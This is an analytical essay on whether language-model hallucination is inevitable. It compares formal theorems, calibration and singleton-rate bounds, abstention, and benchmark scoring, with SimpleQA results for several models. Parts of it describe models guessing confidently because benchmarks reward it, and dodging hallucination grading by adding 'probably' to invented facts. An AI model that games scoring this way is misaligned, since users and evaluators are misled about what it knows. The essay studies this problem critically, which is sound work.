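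For example, a coin that lands heads 10% of the time can produce 2^1000 sequences of 1,000 tosses. Fewer than 2^558 of them have at most 130 heads, so 558 bits are enough to give each of these its own codeword. The other sequences, which are nearly all of the possible ones, get no codeword, but they occur only about one time in a thousand. Engineers accept codes like this, and Suzuki and colleagues infer that hallucination can be negligible wherever information theory works well in practice.

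The analogy supports only a limited conclusion, because errors with the same probability can do more harm when a chatbot makes them. An encoder can check whether a sequence has a code and, if not, send it uncompressed. The rote memoriser also fails visibly, but a chatbot that invents an answer usually doesn't.

Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that whether such errors are acceptable is "no longer a mathematical discussion". Theorem 8 and Theorem 21 are both true, and they can hold for the same ground truth. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli concede that their work offers little insight into probabilities and list measuring the risk of hallucination as an open problem.

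### A finite number of inputs

As Bowen Xu objects, a limit on length makes the number of inputs finite, so the rote memoriser's table could in principle hold every answer. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, reading the 10^47 or so inputs of exactly ten tokens would take about 3 × 10^30 years at a billion per second. At eleven tokens there are about 5 × 10^51 inputs, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but excluding the gibberish would still leave too many. Even if only 50 tokens made sense at each position, there would be about 10^17 inputs of ten tokens, and many prompts run to thousands of tokens.

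In a 1981 argument about intelligence, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a giant table of this kind. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that limiting the conversation's length makes the table finite, and so makes the function computable, but that the table grows exponentially with the length. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), such a table is physically impossible for any domain large enough to be linguistically interesting.

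More of the diagonal argument also applies to a finite input space than the objection suggests. A finite space does rule out infinitely many errors. But if a model has been trained on the first j of N inputs, and j is less than N, the construction can still set f to contradict the model on the next input. Only a state trained on all N inputs avoids this, and with 10^47 inputs no model will ever reach that state. However, the construction guarantees only one error per state, and that error could have a probability of 10^−47.

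### When the future differs from the past

Theorem 21 assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Bowen Xu calls this the Closed World assumption and accepts that, where it holds, more data can largely remove hallucination. He argues that intelligent systems should work under an Open World assumption, which sets no bounds on space, time or tasks and allows the future to differ from the past. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and still expects to be fed on the day it is slaughtered. A machine sent to explore an unfamiliar planet similarly can't expect conditions there to match those on Earth.

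A change in the distribution can make the rote memoriser hallucinate far more often. Suppose it has stored answers for the first ten inputs of the earlier example, 0 to 9, and people then start asking only about later ones, so that input 10 makes up half of all questions, input 11 a quarter, and so on. Its hallucination probability rises from 0.1% to 100%. With twenty stored answers, the same change raises it from one in a million to 0.1%.

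Milder changes do limited damage. If no input becomes more than 100 times as frequent, the hallucination probability can rise by at most a factor of 100, so one in a million becomes at most one in 10,000. The greater danger comes from inputs that were almost absent from the training data and later become common, such as questions about a new law or disease. A developer can collect new data after such a change, but the model may make errors in the meantime.

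*SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports a mismatch of this sort in programs that detect hallucinated passages. One detector, trained mostly on summaries with few hallucinations, predicted low hallucination rates on every test set. These predictions fit a test set from the same source, but not two others in which higher rates were more common. The finding is about detectors, not the models they check, but it supports Bowen Xu's view that a detector has the same problem generalising to new cases.

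Bowen Xu's distinction between false memorisation and false generalisation helps explain what Theorem 21 achieves. The rote memoriser never misremembers its training data, because it returns each stored answer exactly. It rarely needs to generalise either, because with enough data nearly every input is already in the store. For Xu, a system that can't generalise isn't worth having. In his example, a system told that 1+1=2 and that x\*2=x+x should be able to work out 1\*2 without being given the answer.

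His claim that false generalisation is inevitable is stronger than his argument. Past experience cannot guarantee that a model will be right about new cases, but that doesn't mean it will be wrong about any of them. If the world happened to follow the rule that a model had learned, the model would make no errors, although nobody could have known this beforehand. The argument also gives no error rate, so a developer can't use it to determine whether to expect one error in ten or one in a billion.

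Suzuki and colleagues state that differences between the training distribution and the real one are outside the scope of their work, so they don't contradict Bowen Xu. How closely future questions resemble past ones is an empirical matter, and probably differs between train times and breaking news.

### Users who look for errors, and errors that cost a lot

A hallucination probability is based on the assumption that users choose their questions without regard to whether the model will fail. Some users, including safety testers, journalists and fraudsters, look for failures on purpose. To make the rote memoriser fail, they need only type something long and unusual. Even with random questions, an attacker who can send 1,000 a second to a model with a hallucination probability of one in a million will find an error in about 17 minutes on average. The 2024 definition suits these users better,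 since it depends on whether any failing input exists. A developer can correct each error the attacker finds, but this will never remove them all if the model is wrong about infinitely many inputs.

Bowen Xu describes a more extreme opponent, a tester who changes the correct answer after every reply. When the model answers that 1+1 is 2, the tester insists on 3, and once the model has learned this, the tester changes the answer to 4. A fixed ground truth function rules out this tester but still allows one who only chooses the questions.

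Hallucination probability also counts all errors equally. Suppose one question in 10,000 to a medical chatbot concerns the dose of a particular drug, and the chatbot gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its hallucination probability is only 0.01%, but every patient who asks about that dose gets a wrong answer. A developer could reduce this risk by collecting training questions in proportion to the harm a wrong answer would do, rather than to how often people ask them. Theorem 21 would still apply, because it holds for every distribution.

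This remedy works only if the harm from an error is limited. In the first example, suppose that an error on input i costs 2^(i+1) pounds. Input i has probability `(1/2)^(i+1)`, so each input that the rote memoriser has not stored adds one pound to the expected cost of a question. There are infinitely many such inputs, so the expected cost is infinite whether the program has stored ten answers or a million. Real losses have a limit, but the example shows that a small probability of error does not ensure a small expected loss.

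Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli think that errors in decisions about human life are very likely to be unacceptable. They conclude directly from their results that language models cannot be used to make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids, such as a knowledge base or human control. This does not follow, because their theorems are compatible with an error probability far below that of any human expert. Doctors and pilots make mistakes too, so anyone who opposes such uses because no error rate is low enough would have to explain why machines must be perfect.

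## A stranger's date of birth: unpatterned facts and declining to answer

Models also invent answers to questions that require only a fact and no calculation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

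A table of everyone's date of birth is finite, so a program can compute the function that maps each person to a date. For eight billion people, the dates alone would fit in about 9 gigabytes. The obstacles from the earlier examples don't apply, since nobody built this function to contradict a model and looking up a date takes almost no time. Under the 2024 definition, all three of DeepSeek's replies are mismatches, but the theorems don't explain why the model gave them. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli acknowledge that their work does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational reach.

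### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) offers a statistical explanation of hallucination. It studies pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text and becomes what researchers call a base model. The paper defines "factoids" as plausible statements that follow no pattern, such as claims about what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, and it counts false factoids as hallucinations and true ones as facts. The hallucination rate is the probability that the model states a false factoid when it generates text without a prompt.

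Kalai and Vempala's result is about calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. This takes little skill, since she could be calibrated by giving the yearly average every day. For a language model, calibration compares how often the model states factoids with how often they occur in the kind of text it learned from. If a calibrated model states each factoid in some group with a probability of one in a million, those factoids also have an average probability of one in a million in the text.

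To see why calibration leads to errors, suppose the training data are ten sentences, each giving one person's birthday. Five are about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, one about Ana and one about Ben. If we remove one sentence at random, its subject is missing from the other nine only if it was about Ana or Ben, which happens two times in ten. The share of sentences whose subject appears exactly once, here 20%, is therefore an estimate of the chance that the next sentence is about someone new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, and for large samples it is accurate whatever the distribution.

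About 20% of future birthday sentences will be about people not in the training data. A calibrated model has to produce sentences about such people at least about as often, but its data don't determine their birthdays, so 364 out of 365 of these sentences will be false. A model that only repeated its training sentences would never state a falsehood, but it would be miscalibrated because it would state those facts more often than they occur in the text.

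Let MF be the share of the n training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

`hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / false factoids) − 7/√n`

It has these assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, and they contain no falsehoods.
- Each document contains at most one factoid.
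- False factoids far outnumber facts.
- Given the training data, all the factoids that are not in it are equally likely to be true, and equally likely to come up.

The last assumption rules out patterns. If most people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and make fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that drops the second half of this assumption, but *Innovation* points out that this version's bound weakens as the training set grows and eventually becomes vacuous.

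The bound is more useful for facts about lunches than for birthdays. With 1,000 foods and 1,000 places to eat them, each true lunch has about a million false alternatives, so the third term is only 0.0003. A birthday has just 364 false alternatives, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is useless unless more than 82% of the examples appear only once.

### A bound that works for birthdays

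Kalai and colleagues later proved a theorem that covers birthdays and accounts for prompts and abstention. It also appears in the published version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers. The training data pair questions with either the correct answer or "I don't know". Both replies count as valid, and any other plausible reply is an error.

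The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N training examples that contain the only answer to their question in the data. With a probability of at least 99%,

`error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ`

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. The model's error rate is therefore at least 18% minus δ. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound could not be much higher. With only 10,000 examples and the same singleton rate, the third term is 90 percentage points, which makes the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative.

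Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The singleton rate is a share of examples, not of people. In the ten sentences above, two of the four people appear once, so the singleton rate is two in ten, or 20%. The error rate also gives more weight to people whose birthdays come up often.

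The theorem is a special case of a broader argument that compares producing valid statements with recognising them. In the recognition test, half of the statements are valid and half are random errors. A model accepts a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. For any model,

`error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ`

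where δ is the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and under the training distribution.

For example, a model with no information about a stranger might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test, and δ is zero because it accepts nothing. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

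Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ is not zero, the model could predict its training text better by scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down, and a flexible enough model will learn to do this. This also explains why base models seldom abstain. Suppose the training text always gives the date when someone asks for it. In the example with a 20% singleton rate, a model that output "I don't know" for everyone missing from the data would make no errors, but its δ would be about 20%.

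Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination relates to miscalibration and to the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate). The relationship held qualitatively, but its coefficients varied considerably with the data and with the type and size of model. The singleton rate therefore predicts a particular chatbot's error rate poorly.

### Facts with a pattern, and facts that many documents repeat

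Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on "systematic" facts, such as sums, because it can learn the rule behind them. Errors on such facts must therefore have another cause. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

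Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton bound doesn't predict them, since a book or article usually appears in many places, such as bibliographies and its author's web page. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the reason is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The 2024 theorems could not explain why chatbots invent court cases, and the singleton bound can't explain it either when many documents cite the cases.

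### Comparing the theories

| | Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli | Kalai and Vempala | Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Any output other than f(s) | A false factoid | A plausible reply that is not valid |
| Ground truth | A computable function that depends on the model | Facts without a pattern | Random answers, for the singleton bound |
| Models | All computable models | Any model, but the bound is strong only for calibrated ones | The same |
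| "I don't know" | An error unless f returns it | Not considered | Valid |
| Conclusion | Every state makes errors on some function | The hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts seen once | The same, with prompts and abstention |

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli describe their results as more general than Kalai and Vempala's because they apply to all computable models. Their results do cover more models, but Kalai and Vempala's result is more informative about any particular task because it gives an error rate for a kind of fact that people ask about.

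In both arguments, a model has to guess a fact that its data doesn't determine. In the ordering task, the construction set that fact to contradict the guess. With birthdays, chance sets the fact, and there are so many wrong answers that a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365 even without an adversary.

Models also don't have to be calibrated. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after further training. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to the general claim is a program with a database and a calculator that answers a fixed set of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of their paper, also rejects inevitability because models can abstain. Under Definition 4, however, Kalai and colleagues'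 program hallucinates with respect to any function that gives real answers to the other questions. The two sides disagree here mainly about whether "I don't know" is an error.

### Three outcomes instead of two

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli are not consistent on this point. They write, "If an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate." But if f is addition and a model replies "I don't know" to every input in every state, every reply is a mismatch. By their definition, it is a hallucinating model with far more mismatches than the flawed adder. "Never answers" also can't mean that the model produces no output, because their theory requires an output for every input. The remark makes sense only if "hallucinate" has its ordinary meaning of saying something false.

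Letting f return "I don't know" for difficult questions doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gave the right date would then count as hallucinating. The prompt about Kalai's birthday is especially awkward because it asks for the date only "if you know". The right reply therefore depends on which model receives the prompt, but f has the same output for every model. A set of acceptable outputs can include both replies, but then a model that always abstains never counts as hallucinating.

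A better repair allows three outcomes. A reply is correct if it belongs to the acceptable-output set, an abstention if it declines to answer, and wrong otherwise. If nobody could answer from the prompt, as with "What time is it?", then "I can't tell" is in the acceptable-output set and counts as correct. It is now true that a model that never answers never hallucinates, whatever the ground truth function, so Theorem 3 no longer covers every model. The diagonal construction still works against models that keep answering questions outside their training data.

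An evaluator can then report an error rate and an abstention rate. What remains is the accuracy.

### One hundred questions

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses L points.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
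| Cautious model | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Silent model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guesser is the most accurate, but it makes eight times as many false claims as the cautious model. It comes first if false claims aren't penalized, falls behind the cautious model if each one loses a point, and does worse than the model that says nothing if each one loses three.

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L, so answering beats abstaining when

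`p > L/(1 + L)`

A penalty of 1 makes it worthwhile to answer above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the published paper corrects it to 3.) The guesser answers 45 more questions than the cautious model and gets 10 more right (22% of the extra answers), so it scores higher only if the penalty is below 2/7 of a point.

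If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is a better strategy than abstaining. A model that guesses a birthday for each of 365 strangers will, on average, earn one point and make 364 false claims. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance could score lower than a helpful answer with factual errors.

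They argue that such scoring keeps hallucination going because developers choose models and training methods partly by benchmark results. Their review shows that this incentive exists, but not how much of today's hallucination it causes. They add that no single penalty suits every question, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's weight limit. They propose stating the penalty in the prompt so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

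### Measured rates in 2026

Kalai and colleagues tested this proposal on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts, such as the years when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The language model GPT-4.1 graded each reply as correct, incorrect or no answer. In the first test, the prompts did not mention scoring. The researchers ran the first four models below in February 2026 and used the same procedure for the last two.

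| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

For the first four models, the shares of wrong and missing answers were calculated from the published scores, so rounding may have shifted them by about a point. The models ran on default settings, with no adjustment for cost, and newer models have since appeared. The figures are a poor guide to error rates in everyday use, where many questions are easier.

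The ranking changes as it did in the invented example. GPT-5 was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5, but a penalty of one point puts Opus 4.5 slightly ahead. o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini abstained often but was still unreliable, since 57% of the answers it gave were wrong.

When told in the prompt that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Only about 9% of its additional answers were right, so abstaining on those questions had been sensible.

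To reduce errors, Kalai and colleagues also tried having the model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. DeepSeek's three different birthdays would have failed this check, but a myth that a model repeats every time would pass. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% but also cut correct ones from 71% to 61%. Judged by accuracy alone, all four of the larger models did worse with the check. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the check improved their scores at every penalty tested, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had abstained every time, even though the prompt stated the penalty.

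### What abstention costs

Answering "I don't know" is better than giving a wrong date of birth, but it still doesn't provide the date someone needs. Bowen Xu argues against the inevitability theorems that a model can avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by saying it can't solve the problem. But he rejects abstention as a general cure for false generalisation because, in his view, a system that answers only what it has memorised is no better than a database search.

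His objection is convincing for questions like his 1\*2, where a known rule gives the answer, but not for birthdays. No rule leads from other people's birthdays to a stranger's, so a model without the date loses almost nothing by abstaining. Kalai and Vempala's distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts therefore suggests when a model should try to generalise and when it should decline to answer. But the model also has to identify which kind of question it faces, and it can get that wrong too.

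In the framework of Liu and colleagues, only a false claim counts as a hallucination. "I don't know" makes no claim about the birthday, so it can't be a hallucination about the date. A model that makes no claims would therefore never hallucinate, and an evaluator has to measure its usefulness separately.

Hedged answers are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues say that evaluators should not treat "X is likely true" as "X is true". They would judge a hedged statement only if it is falsifiable, and give "X is 70% likely to be true" as an example. "His birthday is probably 3 July" would then not be judged, and a model could avoid being marked as hallucinating by adding "probably" to every date it invents. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three outcomes don't handle replies like "I would guess" either. Checking whether a model's hedges are accurate takes many answers, because "70%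 likely" is a good estimate only if about 70% of such claims are true.
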